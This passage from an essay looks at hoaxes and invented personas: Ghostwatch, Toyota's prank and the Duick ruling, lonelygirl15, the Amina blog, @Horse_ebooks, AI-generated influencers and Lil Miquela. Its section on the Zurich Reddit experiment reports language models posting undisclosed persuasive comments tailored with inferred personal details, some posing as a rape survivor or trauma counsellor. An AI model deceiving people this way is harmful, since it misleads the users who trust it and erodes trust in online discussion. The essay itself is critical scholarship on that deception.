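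SVT had meant to cause some confusion. In a chat after the last episode, a viewer suggested that people might stop paying their television licence if they could no longer tell what was true. SVT replied that it wanted everyone "to question what they see and hear". But general suspicion doesn't enable a viewer to check a police spokesperson on television. One respondent said that nothing else on television had had a stronger influence, and that they no longer knew what attitude to take to anything.

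Waern and Denward believe that neither SVT nor P wanted to deceive active participants, but they still call the result "unfortunate and unethical", because people had joined what they thought was a serious search. Waern had earlier co-written research papers on the Prosopopeia games, so it is hard to dismiss the criticism as an outsider's distaste for such games.

### Ghostwatch and the viewer who tuned in late

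The BBC had similar trouble fifteen years earlier. On Halloween night in 1992, BBC1 showed *Ghostwatch*, a drama filmed that summer but presented as a live investigation of a haunted house in north-west London. The veteran broadcaster Michael Parkinson presented from the studio, and Sarah Greene, whom children knew from their own programmes, reported from the house. The drama ended with Greene in danger and the ghost loose in the BBC.

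Its writer, Stephen Volk, recalled in *Classic Fortean Times article resurrected!* (2015), a reprint of a 2003 article, that the team had expected people to be puzzled for two minutes, or perhaps five. Some viewers never believed it, while others believed it from beginning to end. One of Volk's friends believed it throughout, even though he had told her the week before that he had a drama on that night. When he reminded her, she described her reaction to seeing Parkinson: "I thought you must have got it wrong".

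The programme did carry signs that it was fiction. It opened with the title sequence of Screen One, a series of dramas, followed by cards that named the stars and credited Volk as the writer. Jonathan Powell, the controller of BBC1, had insisted on the drama tag and the credits only two days before the broadcast, according to a New Statesman article that VMPhil (2017) quoted in *Ghostwatch*, on a television forum. The producers had worried that viewers would miss the joke.

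These signs were brief and all came at the start. *(G)hosting Television*, by Steward and Zborowski, points out that the programme began at 9.25pm, when programmes on other channels were still running, so many people probably switched over after the credits. Those who watched from the beginning had just seen the news and weather on the same channel. They then heard an announcer call the programme a Screen One film but also an outside broadcast in which it was hard to separate fact from fiction. Within the story, Parkinson twice reassured viewers that nothing supernatural was happening, and he called the haunting a hoax when one of the daughters was caught making the noises. Viewers waiting for the BBC to admit to a trick therefore heard an admission that was part of the plot.

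The BBC had also arranged a form of disclosure for viewers who phoned in. The telephone number on the screen was real, members of a psychical research society answered it, and staff on the BBC's general line had instructions to reassure anxious viewers. But the lines jammed. By one often repeated figure, 20,000 people were trying to get through at once, and those who got the engaged tone heard no explanation. The BBC did not provide one when the programme ended, either. It went straight to a trailer for a season of horror films, with a demon's face and an announcer who gasped and laughed nervously. Volk later thought a plain announcement at that point could have prevented much of the anger.

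When viewers confronted the producers on a BBC complaints programme two weeks later, they mostly blamed the announcements around *Ghostwatch* rather than the drama. Volk remembers that some were furious but kept adding that "as a programme" it was brilliant. They accepted that a ghost story might deceive them, but they expected the channel's announcer to tell them what they were watching. The parapsychologist Susan Blackmore, whose comments appear with Volk's article, similarly thought that the programme "treated the audience unfairly" and that its warnings were inadequate.

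The audience was 11.1 million, and the Broadcasting Standards Council, then the regulator for such complaints, received 35 formal complaints at the time. Neither number measures how many people were deceived, since most people who feel cheated by a programme never complain to a regulator.

Martin Denham, an eighteen-year-old with learning difficulties, became preoccupied with the programme and took his own life five days after the broadcast. His parents also complained, and held the BBC responsible. The coroner did not mention the programme in his verdict, according to The Independent's *Ghostwatch*, and nobody has established that it caused Denham's death. Two doctors also reported post-traumatic stress disorder in two ten-year-old boys who had watched the programme, though other doctors thought the boys had suffered a brief anxiety reaction.

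The Council first refused to consider the parents' complaint, and they challenged the refusal in the High Court. The Council eventually ruled on 27 June 1995, according to Mental Floss' *Ghostwatch*. Williams's *BBC criticised over 'Ghostwatch' drama* reports that the Council found some scenes excessively frightening and criticised the BBC for failing to give adequate warning, even though it had trailed the programme as a drama. In the Council's view, hints that the investigation was not real fell short of what the BBC owed its viewers. The Council did not object to fiction in the form of a live broadcast, but it judged the signals by whether they were enough for the audience. By that standard, an accurate credit could still be inadequate if it appeared for only a few seconds.

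The director, Lesley Manning, gave much the same defence as SVT later did, saying the team had wanted to suggest that "you shouldn't believe everything you see on TV". Both broadcasters taught that lesson by making themselves somewhat less credible, and the BBC has never shown *Ghostwatch* again.

### People who never agreed to play

Viewers of *Ghostwatch* could switch it off, but bystanders may find it harder to leave because the players or the operator come to them.

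In January 2002, four players of the Go Game ran into the lobby of the San Francisco Hilton. Their mission was to hang a banner from an overpass they didn't know how to reach. A hotel employee asked if he could help. The game hired actors, known as plants, and the team had already met two that day, so they assumed he was a third. He turned them down at first, but plants were sometimes told to act reluctant, so the players kept pressing him until he led them out through a staff exit.

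McGonigal, who had written that day's game, learned about the employee when the players said their favourite part was the plant in the hotel, which she hadn't written. The players were delighted to hear the truth, and she presents the story as an example of how a game can make people bolder and more inventive in ordinary life, as it probably did for these four. But she doesn't report what the employee thought, or whether he got into trouble for letting strangers with a five-foot-high banner through a staff door.

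The players also had no way to recognise a refusal, because they had learned to hear "no" as a line in the script. This took away a bystander's simplest way to stay out of the game. The Go Game deliberately encouraged this. In one mission, players were warned that a character called the Speaker "could be anyone, anywhere", and that they could identify the Speaker only by circling the person and dancing wildly. When Elan Lee, the designer of The Beast, played in Seattle, his team sat chanting for a long time in front of a man who had no idea what was going on. McGonigal calls this a wonderful misreading, and the man may well have been amused, but he had not agreed to take part.

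Players can make the same mistake about one another. *Narrative Friction in Alternate Reality Games* (Stenros, Holopainen and colleagues, 2011) draws on interviews with players of Conspiracy For Good, a 2010 game that P helped to create. Some of them had mistaken fellow players for actors. That matters less, because those players had at least agreed to take part.

### Terms for a personality test

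Toyota's "Your Other You" campaign for the Matrix car deliberately drew in bystanders. ABA Journal's *Joke May Be on Toyota re Online Prank* reports that the company aimed the campaign at young men. A visitor to Toyota's website could nominate a friend or acquaintance for a prank and supply personal details about them. The target then received an email, apparently from the person who had nominated them, with a link to a "Personality Evaluation". To continue, the target had to scroll through terms and conditions and tick a box.

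Amber Duick was one of the people nominated. Soon afterwards she began to get emails from a stranger who called himself Sebastian Bowler. He wrote that he was coming to Los Angeles to lie low at her place "till it all blows over", and that he was bringing Trigger, apparently his pit bull. The next day he correctly quoted her previous home address. His MySpace page presented him as a hard-drinking English football fan. Over several days he sent pictures and videos from his drive across the country and described his efforts to shake off the police. A man claiming to manage a motel billed her for damage that Bowler had done there. The last email linked to a video revealing that Bowler was fictional and the whole thing was an advertisement.

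Duick sued Toyota and its advertising agency, Saatchi & Saatchi, in September 2009 for at least $10 million. The companies replied that she had accepted the terms, which required disputes to be settled by private arbitration instead of in court. The trial judge refused to send the case to arbitration, and the California Court of Appeal agreed in *Duick v. Toyota Motor Sales* (2011).

Its reasoning depended on a distinction between two kinds of fraud. In fraud in the inducement, a person knows what they are signing but signs because of a lie, such as a car seller's lie about mileage. A contract exists, but the person may cancel it. In fraud in the inception, the person is mistaken about what the document is. Because they never agreed to its real subject, there is no contract, and none of its clauses binds them, including an arbitration clause.

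The court put Duick's case in the second group. Toyota had titled both the web page and the terms "Personality Evaluation", which led her to think she was only taking a personality test. The terms did mention a five-day "digital experience" and an "interactive experience", and warned that Toyota might send emails, texts and phone calls. The judges read the terms in full and concluded that no reasonable reader would have understood that she was agreeing to be pranked. The warning about messages from Toyota also didn't prepare her for a motel bill from a stranger with no visible connection to the company.

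Duick said that she didn't remember ticking the box and that technical faults had made the terms impossible to read in full. The court didn't need to settle either point, because it held that even if she had ticked the box and read every word, she could not have learned what the companies meant to do to her. It also made no finding that they had intended to mislead her, since what mattered was how the terms would look to a reasonable person in her position.

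The ruling decided only that Duick could take her claims to court, not whether the prank was unlawful or Toyota owed her money. Still, it counts against any operator who argues that a person who clicks "I agree" has agreed to whatever follows. Many people overlooked or discounted the essential fact in the *Marika* pop-up, but Toyota's terms omitted it, so more careful reading would not have helped. The acquaintance who nominated Duick could not agree on her behalf, and the video at the end came too late for her to refuse.

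People can agree to be surprised without knowing what the surprise will be. This answers an objection Toyota might raise, that a prank can't work if the victim knows about it, though the court accepted that pranksters have no reason to warn their target. *The Malthusian Paradox*, by Evans, Flintham and Martindale, describes a game of the same name that two artists staged in the English East Midlands in 2012. It began with a public lecture by a fictional scientist. Partway through, three men with guns burst in, ordered the audience to stay seated, knocked the scientist down and dragged him away. The posters and fliers had advertised the lecture as the opening of an alternate reality game but didn't mention the gunmen. The organisers waited until after the abduction to invite people to join the fictional resistance and provide an email address and phone number. About 300 people signed up over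 the course of the game.

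## What happened when invented online people were exposed?

Toyota eventually revealed its own prank. Many people who invent a character online do not plan to do so, so their audience learns the truth from a reporter, a suspicious follower or a forum's moderators. In several exposures between 2006 and 2026, the more people had given to the character, the greater the harm. Viewers of an invented teenager had given her sympathy and advice, while supporters of an invented prisoner had spent days trying to get her released. Anger did not follow the same pattern, and some of the longest-lasting resentment came from people who had given very little and had merely mistaken a human for a bot.

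The evidence is mostly press reports and posts by people who cared enough to write. They show what the makers did and the kinds of reactions people had, but not how common each reaction was.

### lonelygirl15

In June 2006, a fictional sixteen-year-old called Bree began posting YouTube videos about boys, her family and her boring home town under the name lonelygirl15. According to Tubefilter's *20 years of YouTube* (2025), Miles Beckett, a former doctor, and Mesh Flinders, a screenwriter, created her. The actress Jessica Lee Rose played her, and Amanda Goodfried, who was married to the team's business manager, ran Bree's social media accounts.

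*Bull in a china shop* (Bakioğlu, 2014) draws on hundreds of fan videos, thousands of comments and interviews, most of them from 2006 and 2007. The makers neither confirmed nor denied that Bree was fictional, and the uncertainty helped the videos spread. As early as the third video, some viewers guessed she was publicity for a film. Others took her for a girl in distress and sent her heartfelt advice.

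The sceptics investigated her much as the Cloudmakers had investigated The Beast. One found that somebody had registered a supposed fan site before the first video appeared. Another found a trademark application by Greg Goodfried, the business manager. In September, three fans set a trap for whoever was reading Bree's email and traced them to a computer at Creative Artists Agency, the talent agency that represented the makers. The team published a letter thanking its "incredible fans" and announcing "the birth of a new art form", but did not name the actress. *The identity of LonelyGirl15* (Foremski and Foremski, 2006) named her a few days later, after Matt Foremski found her old MySpace page in Google's cache.

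The Cloudmakers had treated such discoveries as spoilers because they already knew they were in a story. Some of Bree's viewers felt betrayed when they learned that the girl they had been advising did not exist, and several posted videos complaining that the makers had treated them like idiots. Accusing comments continued for months, and Bakioğlu reports that the outrage almost ended the show. Rose told the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *On the Internet* (2006) that she understood the disappointment of people who had invested emotionally, but that they could "continue to watch if they like". Ten years later, she told the NZ Herald that for many fans, finding out had been like losing a friend.

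The makers said they had never meant to trick anyone and invited viewers to help shape the story. The show continued as open fiction until 2008, and a cult killed Bree at the end of the first season. Tubefilter reports that viewership jumped after the reveal and that the channel became the most-subscribed on YouTube. In Goffman's terms, the makers had turned a fabrication into a keying, and the videos still worked as a thriller once everyone knew that Bree was a character. When the show carried product placements for Neutrogena, its audience already knew it was a commercial production.

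The exposure was international news, which probably brought in many viewers who had never believed in Bree. They could easily have outnumbered the viewers who left, so the jump in viewing doesn't show that the people who had been fooled forgave the makers. The viewers who stayed also got less than the makers had promised. As the show grew, the team separated official material from fans' contributions because of legal worries, and the plan to write the story with them proved unworkable.

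Game designers argued about how the makers could have avoided the backlash. In Universe Creation 101's *Launching Strategy*, Christy Dena named lonelygirl15 as a recent example and suggested launching such works among experienced ARG players, who would quickly tell everyone else that the works were fiction. The designer Steve Peters replied that this would shrink the audience, and that makers should instead use signals their audience would recognise. His example of a failure was *Save My Husband*, a kidnapping mystery promoted to visitors of sites such as Cute Overload, who had no reason to expect a game. He thought setting it in an absurdly named country might have prevented much of the anger. Bree's makers did eventually provide similar signals. By early September her videos described a secretive religion and a mysterious ceremony, and regular followers were sure they were watching some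 kind of game, but viewers had been sending her advice since June.

### A Gay Girl in Damascus

Bree's fans could still enjoy the story after they learned she was invented. Readers of *A Gay Girl in Damascus* didn't have that consolation, because they had followed the blog as testimony. It was supposedly the diary of Amina Arraf, a 25-year-old lesbian living in Syria during the uprising of 2011. The Committee to Protect Journalists' *Beyond the Amina hoax* (2011) says the blog gave many people an emotional connection to a distant crisis. Journalists followed it too.

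On 6 June, a post in the name of Amina's cousin announced that the security services had seized her. Naharnet's *U.S. Man Comes Clean on 'Gay Girl in Damascus' Blog Hoax* reports that, according to the post, three armed men snatched her off the street and bundled her into a car. The Carolinian's *How an American man invented Syria’s most famous lesbian activist* (2025) describes a poster that readers circulated calling for her release. Activists, bloggers and officials spent the following days looking for her, according to Global Voices' *Syria* (2011).

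The search for Amina exposed the hoax because it led people to look for somebody who had met her. IBTimes UK's *A Gay Girl in Damascus is a hoax* reports that activists grew suspicious when nobody in Damascus had heard of her or her cousin. The photographs of Amina then turned out to show Jelena Lecic, a Croatian woman living in London who had nothing to do with the blog. NPR, The Electronic Intifada and others debunked the rest of the life story.

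On 12 June, Tom MacMaster, a forty-year-old American student at the University of Edinburgh, posted an "Apology to readers". He admitted that he was the sole author of every post (New Statesman, 2011). He also wrote that he had never expected so much attention and that the narrative voice "may have been fictional", although he had made the woman up. Mallinson, in *The story of a gay girl in Damascus*, thought he did not seem particularly sorry.

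MacMaster's surprise at the attention might excuse the early posts, since he may not have expected many readers when he began. It does not excuse the invented kidnapping, which gave what was by then a large following an urgent reason to act. Readers of a novel may be moved by the heroine's arrest, but they don't have to do anything about it. On the blog, the kidnapping was in effect an appeal for help. Strangers answered it for six days while MacMaster said nothing, though he could have ended the search at any time with one more post.

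In *“Gay Girl in Damascus” comes out as Tom MacMaster, Istanbul*, a +972 Magazine writer was relieved above all that no young woman called Amina was being tormented by the Syrian government. The writer also listed the time, sleep and emotion that readers had wasted on her. Others were furious on behalf of real Syrians, fearing that governments and journalists would now doubt genuine dissidents. The Committee to Protect Journalists used the publicity to point to real cases in the region.

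None of these reports identifies a detainee who lost support because of the hoax, and the +972 writer doubted that it would much help a government that already had so little credibility. Even so, the hoax risked reducing sympathy for imprisoned Syrians who had nothing to do with the blog, and they were in far more danger than the employee at the San Francisco Hilton.

MacMaster could hardly have continued Amina as an openly fictional character, as happened with lonelygirl15, because people had read her blog believing she was a real woman in Damascus.

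### @Horse_ebooks

Followers of @Horse_ebooks made the opposite mistake and took a man for a machine. The Twitter account was automated at first. Bucher (2014), in *About a Bot*, traces it to Alexey Kouznetsov, a Russian web developer who launched it in August 2010 to advertise an online bookshop. In September 2011 Jacob Bakkila, an artist who worked at BuzzFeed, made a deal with Kouznetsov, switched off the program and began choosing the tweets himself from obscure corners of the internet. His first was "You will undoubtedly look on this moment with shock and". Followers had no notice of the change, and for two years a growing number of them admired what they took for accidental poetry.

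On 24 September 2013, Susan Orlean revealed in *The New Yorker* that the account was human. Jacob Harris, a programmer at *The New York Times*, compared the news to loving computer chess and "finding out Deep Blue has a guy inside". The technologist Dan Sinker asked what he could rely on if he couldn't rely on a bot to be a bot. Robinson Meyer wrote in *The Atlantic* that people had enjoyed the account partly because an algorithm does not need an audience, then learned that somebody had been performing for them all along. Three months later, Harris tweeted that many people were "still angry and hurt".

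Bakkila defended the deception as art. The Dish's *The Great Horse_eBooks Hoax* (2013) reports that he told an interviewer he had never scheduled a tweet and considered the late nights part of the work. He and his collaborator Thomas Bender also answered questions in a New York gallery, where, according to Digital Trends, a sign explained that he had performed "in secret, as a spambot". They timed the revelation to coincide with the launch of their next project, an interactive video called *Bear Stearns Bravo*. Grantland's *Why Are We So Disappointed by the Unmasking of @Horse_ebooks?* observed that a request for $7 towards the video did not console people who were already disappointed.

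These followers had given the account little beyond attention and affection, and the tweets were as funny after the reveal as before. But a strange and beautiful line that had seemed like a lucky find from a broken program became an ordinary piece of writing once followers learned that a man had chosen it. Bucher argues that people were mourning the loss of a belief in what machines could do more than the loss of a companion. That fits Harris and Sinker, who both worked with code, though other followers just missed the tweets.

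Bucher also found admiration and indifference, and took much of the evidence from journalists and technologists with a public platform. The account stopped posting, so nobody can tell how many disappointed followers would have stayed. But the reaction shows that pretending to be automated can do harm. An operator who has people write a supposed AI's messages and one who passes off a language model as a person both deceive the audience about whether a person is writing.

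### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

On Reddit's r/changemyview (CMV) forum, a user posts an opinion, invites others to change it, and awards a "delta" to anyone who succeeds. The forum had 3.8 million members, according to Ho (2025). Its rules forbid undisclosed bots and AI-generated comments.

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly entered these arguments with language models. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, describe the procedure and analyse the archive that moderators later released. The researchers compared three kinds of comment:

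- Generic comments came from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, without personal information about the user.
- Personalised comments came from the same models, which also received the user's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation. Another model had guessed these details from the user's past posts.
- "Community aligned" comments came from a version of GPT-4o trained further on old comments that had won deltas.

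For each post, the system wrote sixteen possible replies, and a language model compared them in a tournament. The winning reply was posted after a random delay. The researchers said they had checked every comment by hand to make sure it was harmless.

The archive contains 1,532 comments from 33 accounts, although PC Gamer reported more than 1,700. Jaidka and Ahmed found a first-person claim to some identity in 657 of them, or 42.9 per cent. They used a language model to count these claims and found no systematic errors in a sample of 100 identity labels. Their category is broad, covering occupations as well as traumas. But the moderators listed accounts that had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse, a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter and a patient who had received poor care in a foreign hospital. One comment gave a first-person account of being abused at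 fifteen by a woman of twenty-two.

The researchers told the moderators on 17 March 2025, after the experiment had ended. The moderators complained to the university and waited for its answer before telling users on 26 April. In their announcement, preserved in the AI Incident Database's *META* (2025), they called the experiment psychological manipulation. They also alleged that the researchers had described "values based arguments" to the ethics commission, then switched to personalised ones without consulting it again. The moderators asked for an apology, a review of how the study was approved, and an end to plans for publication.

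The university gave the principal investigator a formal warning and promised stricter scrutiny of future studies, including coordination with communities beforehand. It said that it could not forbid publication and that the project had produced important insights at minimal risk. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer called the researchers' conduct "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". 404 Media reported that the company was preparing formal legal demands. The draft paper was no longer publicly available.

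The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rules but defended the secrecy, arguing that saying an AI had written the comments "would have rendered the study unfeasible". Their defence has some merit, because they wanted to know how persuasive the comments would be in an ordinary argument, and labelling each one would have changed the argument.

The need for secrecy explains why the researchers didn't label the comments, but not why they didn't tell the moderators about the study. The moderators said they would have refused permission, so the researchers would probably have lost their chosen site if they had asked, but a likely refusal is a poor reason for not asking. Secrecy also doesn't explain why the software posed as a rape survivor, since a study can hide that software is writing the comments without inventing a crime.

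The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had recently tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum. That method avoids experimenting on users, though it can't show whether a live opponent would change their mind. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) later studied secret persuasion in daily life with people who had enrolled as participants. Some used a chatbot with hidden instructions to argue against their position on universal basic income whenever it could do so without arousing suspicion. Their attitudes moved by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved another group's by 0.36. The participants knew they were talking to software, so the experiment did not test the effect of comments from apparent humans, as the Zurich study had tried to do. It does show that researchers can hide the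 purpose of a conversation without hiding that one party is a machine.

The harm to CMV's users is harder to measure than the number of comments. They had offered honest opinions and, in some cases, changed them. One reader who commented on Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) asked why the source should matter if the words had their effect. Perhaps it doesn't matter for a purely logical argument, since anyone can check the logic. But Jaidka and Ahmed found appeals to personal experience in 64.7 per cent of the comments. Someone who changes their mind about sexual abuse because a survivor has described it is relying on that survivor being real, and can't tell from the text that the survivor was invented.

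The damage may also extend to people who never met the bots. Sara Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether users would still trust that they were arguing with humans, and whether the forum could serve its purpose if they didn't. Another commenter at Retraction Watch expected to become "unpersuadable" if such bots were common. Some of the roughly 1,500 replies to the moderators' announcement also discussed trust. These immediate reactions don't show whether people later left CMV or became more suspicious there.

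### Emily Hart and Jessica Foster

Emily Hart, an AI-generated character presented as a blonde nurse who supported Donald Trump and went ice fishing in a bikini, gained more than 10,000 Instagram followers within weeks in early 2026. Ej Dickson of *WIRED* found her creator, a 22-year-old medical student in northern India who goes by "Sam". In KQED's *The Emily Hart Saga, Part 1*, he says he made her pictures with Google's Gemini and wrote captions about abortion and deportation that he did not believe. He wanted to draw followers to Fanvue, a subscription site where he sold AI-generated nudes of her.

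Her Instagram profile had no AI label. Followers there gave her attention and agreed with her politics. Some moved to Fanvue, where they also gave her money and told her about their loneliness, their failing marriages and the deaths of relatives. Sam could let a Fanvue feature generate the replies from earlier chats.

Sam says he told paying subscribers that she was artificially generated. He says two or three replied that they had guessed and would support her anyway because she supported Trump, and that many others felt the same. Dickson concludes that most of these men don't care whether the woman is real. That is a lot to infer from the memory of one operator, especially one accused of running a scam. Dickson also reports that some buyers asked whether she was real or AI, so at least those buyers wanted to know.

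By Sam's own account, the disclosure came only after people had paid to subscribe. It was also incomplete, because a subscriber who learned that Emily's body was synthetic still did not know that a man in India was reading his messages and watching the videos he sent.

Jessica Foster, a supposed American soldier, reached a far larger audience. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Thousands have swooned over this MAGA dream girl. She’s made with AI* (2026), a report from *The Washington Post*, says she gained more than a million Instagram followers in four months with pictures of herself beside Trump, Vladimir Putin and fighter jets. The Army could find no record of her, and her uniform suggested she was a staff sergeant at some times and a one-star general at others. Her Instagram account had no AI label either. On Fanvue, which labels such models as "generated or enhanced", she promised to answer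 every message but asked for patience "since i am not a robot", with a winking face.

The Daily Beast reported that *Fast Company* and the Spanish newspaper *Marca* had already exposed her. Some of the 100,000 comments on her posts also called her AI, though many people only sent hearts. Her anonymous operator did not reply when the *Post* asked for comment, and soon posted a new picture of her on a military vessel in the Strait of Hormuz.

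None of this reporting shows that either woman changed anyone's vote. Joan Donovan, who studies media manipulation at Boston University, worries more about what the operators of such accounts could do next, because they could also send wartime propaganda to the people who came to buy pictures. Exposure gave followers little protection against this. NDTV's *MAGA Fell In Love With A Blonde US Army Soldier* reported that after Foster's account came down, others appeared in its place, and their followers had to work out the truth again.

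## How did virtual influencers tell followers what they were?

Jessica Foster's followers had to work out for themselves that no such soldier existed. Lil Miquela's followers were in much the same position for two years after her Instagram account opened in April 2016 without explaining what she was. The account gave an explanation in April 2018, in Miquela's voice, during a staged quarrel with another invented woman. It said she was a robot, not a human being, which was the same half-truth as in her profile line. The human team behind her worked for Brud, a Los Angeles company.

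### Two years of guessing

Miquela Sousa was supposedly a nineteen-year-old Brazilian-American model and singer. She posted selfies, wore Prada and supported Black Lives Matter. Her early pictures looked like stills from a video game, so many followers suspected she was computer-generated. Others thought she was a real girl using heavy filters. The Trinitonian, a student newspaper, reported at the time on a theory that she was a marketing campaign for a new *Sims* game, which she denied.

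Brud encouraged followers to guess what Miquela was. In WBUR's *RIP Lil Miquela*, a 2024 podcast episode, the writer Mercedes Gonzales-Bazan recalls a public document on the company's website that asked whether Miquela was real and answered "as real as Rihanna". The YouTuber Shane Dawson asked her the same question by phone in 2017. According to BuzzFeed News' *Is Virtual Instagram Star Lil Miquela Magic, Or Just Marketing?*, she replied that she was "really here" and was "really DM'ing people". Somebody was in fact answering her messages. Dawson was making entertainment and may not have minded the dodge, but a follower who asked in earnest would have learned no more from it than he did.

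When the operator didn't say what Miquela was, people judged from how she dressed and what she posted. The Trinitonian's writer thought she was less likely to be an advertisement because she wore clothes by small independent designers, and counted her posts about social justice as evidence against the theory that she was computer-generated. These would be sensible ways to judge a real person, but Miquela was a character designed by Brud.

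In a later profile by Sequoia Capital, which invested in Brud, founder Trevor McFedries said he had wanted a celebrity who was aspirational but clearly artificial. Yet according to the same profile, fans were still unsure in 2017 whether Miquela was computer-generated. McFedries also cited the manufactured stars of his childhood, including Alvin and the Chipmunks and the pop duo Milli Vanilli, as proof that people could love an illustration or a band with a fake backstory. Milli Vanilli is a strange precedent because its fans, unlike those of the Chipmunks, were deceived. They believed that the two men sang on their records, and the duo lost its Grammy in 1990 when it emerged that other people had sung.

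### The hack

On 17 April 2018 a blonde, Trump-supporting, computer-generated model called Bermuda appeared to seize Miquela's account. She deleted Miquela's posts and put up selfies with captions calling Miquela "a fake ass person", as Dazed's *So, a Trump-supporting CGI model hacked Lil Miquela's IG account* reported. According to a timeline in 1E9's *Lil Miquela*, Bermuda gave Miquela 48 hours to tell the world the truth. Axios' *The twisted world of social media influencers* (2018) reported that, according to Instagram, there was no sign anyone had compromised the account.

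Miquela's confession followed on 19 April. CNNMoney's *Instagram star isn't what she seems. But brands are buying in* (2018) quotes her as writing "I am not a human being" and then "I'm a robot." The Society Pages also quotes the line "I cry and I laugh and I dream". In the story, she had only just found out that she was a robot. Daniel Cain, a genius who headed the Silicon Valley firm Cain Intelligence, had built her to be a servant. According to a passage in Mundane Magazine, Brud had stolen her and "re-programmed" her to be free, and had then lied to her about what she was.

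On 20 April Brud confirmed this story in a statement under its own name. The company said it had saved Miquela from Cain Intelligence, and it apologised to her personally (Garnet & Black, *Decoding Lil Miquela*, 2018).

Neither Cain nor his firm, Cain Intelligence, existed, but the firm had a website with charts of its supposed progress in speech recognition. Big Think found a claim there that Cain saved his clients $6.8 billion a year. Brud had made Bermuda as well as Miquela, but reports differ on how openly it admitted this. VRROOM's *Virtual Influencer Parents Make Very Real Money* (2018), a copy of a TechCrunch article, says that Brud "outed itself" as the company behind both characters and a third, Blawko. BuzzFeed News wrote that Brud had not publicly admitted to making Bermuda or staging the hack. Hypebeast's *The Makers of AI Influencer Lil Miquela Receive $6 Million USD Funding*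 reported that the company had manufactured the drama to get media attention, just as news of its funding broke.

Each statement in the affair combined something true with something invented:

| Statement | True | Invented |
|---|---|---|
| Bermuda: Miquela is lying to you | Miquela had avoided saying what she was | The hack, and Bermuda herself |
| Miquela: I'm a robot and didn't know it | She was not human | The robot, and its shock at finding out |
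| Miquela: Brud chose my identity to sell me to brands | Brud designed her and she worked for brands | Her anger at the company that wrote the post |
| Brud: we rescued her from Cain Intelligence | Brud was behind Miquela | The rescue, and Cain Intelligence |

### A robot nobody built

Brud could argue that the robot marked the story as fiction, as the year 2142 did in The Beast, because readers would recognize a wicked tycoon and a machine with hurt feelings as comic-book material. BuzzFeed News thought it hardly mattered whether anyone believed in the robot. Some followers seem to have joined in happily. One told Miquela that her Spanish class loved her, and another added the hashtag "#robotfeelingsmatter".

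But unlike a moon campus, which was impossible in 2018, a company with a talking AI character was only ahead of its time, and writers covering the affair repeated parts of the story as fact. Dazed credited Bermuda to an "AI company" called Cain Intelligence. Axios reported the political views on Cain's website without mentioning that the firm was fictional. Two months later CNNMoney correctly called Miquela a computer-generated image, but it also said that Brud specialised in artificial intelligence and robotics. Brud described itself that way, but Big Think found little evidence for it. In November, the student magazine Garnet & Black concluded that the hack had made it clear that Miquela was "not a troll account controlled by a human". The writer may have been half joking, but humans did control the account, and the confession had helped to hide them.

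This mistake matters most for the fans who wrote to her. Fans who believe a robot reads their messages may confide things they would not tell a marketing team. Readers of Horse_ebooks also mistook a man for a machine, but most of them only read his tweets.

Tsioukantana (2026), in *Virtual Influencers, fluid identities and decentralized companies*, explains that Miquela could not respond to anyone in real time. To simulate a video call with a fan, Brud's staff would have had to prepare the pictures and record a voice beforehand. Tsioukantana still objects to definitions that treat such characters as masks for the humans who control them, and wants scholars to consider how Miquela describes herself. That is a reasonable way to study a character, but her description is a poor guide for followers because Brud wrote it.

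Brud's own statement did further damage because the company, the only source that could have given followers a straight answer, used it to continue the story. Electronic Arts had done the same when it emailed Majestic players about a fictional fire. A follower who doubted Miquela and checked with Brud would have found that it supported her account.

The confession came close to disclosing a commercial interest. In the passage quoted by the Trinitonian, Miquela wrote that "'Brown' was a choice made by a corporation" and that Brud had wanted to sell her to brands. But she presented this as a grievance in a story and didn't identify which posts were advertisements. After the confession, a commenter asked what skin care she used. Axios noted that she credited particular hair products for her "silky" locks, that none of her posts had an "ad" label, and that it was unclear whether anyone had paid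 for the praise.

The admission doesn't seem to have driven people away. Miquela had about a million Instagram followers at the time and 2.6 million by 2024. *The influencers with millions of followers who don't actually exist* (Durante, 2026) gives 2.5 million in March 2026. As with lonelygirl15, though, the publicity could have brought in enough new followers to hide how many left. Gonzales-Bazan thinks that the confusion attracted people and that Brud had little else to offer once it wore off. By 2024 Miquela was posting less, and a BMW commercial had drawn little attention. That decline came years after the admission, so boredom is a better explanation for it than a sense of betrayal.

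Followers who knew her only as a robot also had no reason to wonder whether she had a new owner. The blockchain company Dapper Labs bought Brud in 2021, and McFedries planned to let fans who held digital tokens help write her stories and share in the proceeds.

### An identity chosen by a company

Brud gave Miquela an ethnically ambiguous look to appeal to a diverse generation, according to Sequoia's profile. Her makers also said, according to WBUR's programme, that they had picked her age and ethnicity because the media underrepresented both. Critics objected that a brand could now hire an invented woman of colour while real ones were looking for the same work. An anonymous source close to the company made the matter more awkward by telling BuzzFeed that Miquela's struggle for robot rights would be "a parallel for civil rights".

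Gonzales-Bazan also objected that the people behind Miquela looked nothing like the character and, as far as she had seen, were mainly white. She may be right about the staff, but McFedries, the founder, is Black. Gonzales-Bazan had done academic research on Miquela, and if she gave listeners such an incomplete picture of the makers, ordinary followers were unlikely to have a better one. Her objection doesn't depend on the founder's race, though, because a company chose Miquela's ethnicity for its appeal and collected the fees.

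Hill (2026), in *TikTok And Instagram Nix AI-Influencers That Cosplay Black Women*, reports that both companies are taking steps to remove AI-generated influencers that appear to use Black women's content without their consent. Labeling these influencers "AI" would not address the main complaint, because the women object to the use of their work.

Miquela's makers also drew criticism for the experiences they invented for her. In a 2019 video, she described sharing a hired car with a man who leaned in, whispered "Are you real?" and put his hand on her leg. WBUR reports that viewers accused her of co-opting real victims' stories and treating their experiences lightly. The video is no longer online.

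Miquela had announced a year earlier that she was a robot, so most of the angry viewers probably knew that no assault had taken place. Few people object to a novel or film just because it invents an assault, but Miquela's video copied the form of a survivor's testimony to the camera, on behalf of a character who also advertised clothes. The video also had the harasser ask her followers' most reasonable question, whether she was real. She complains in the video that she gets this question every day in the comments and finds it rude.

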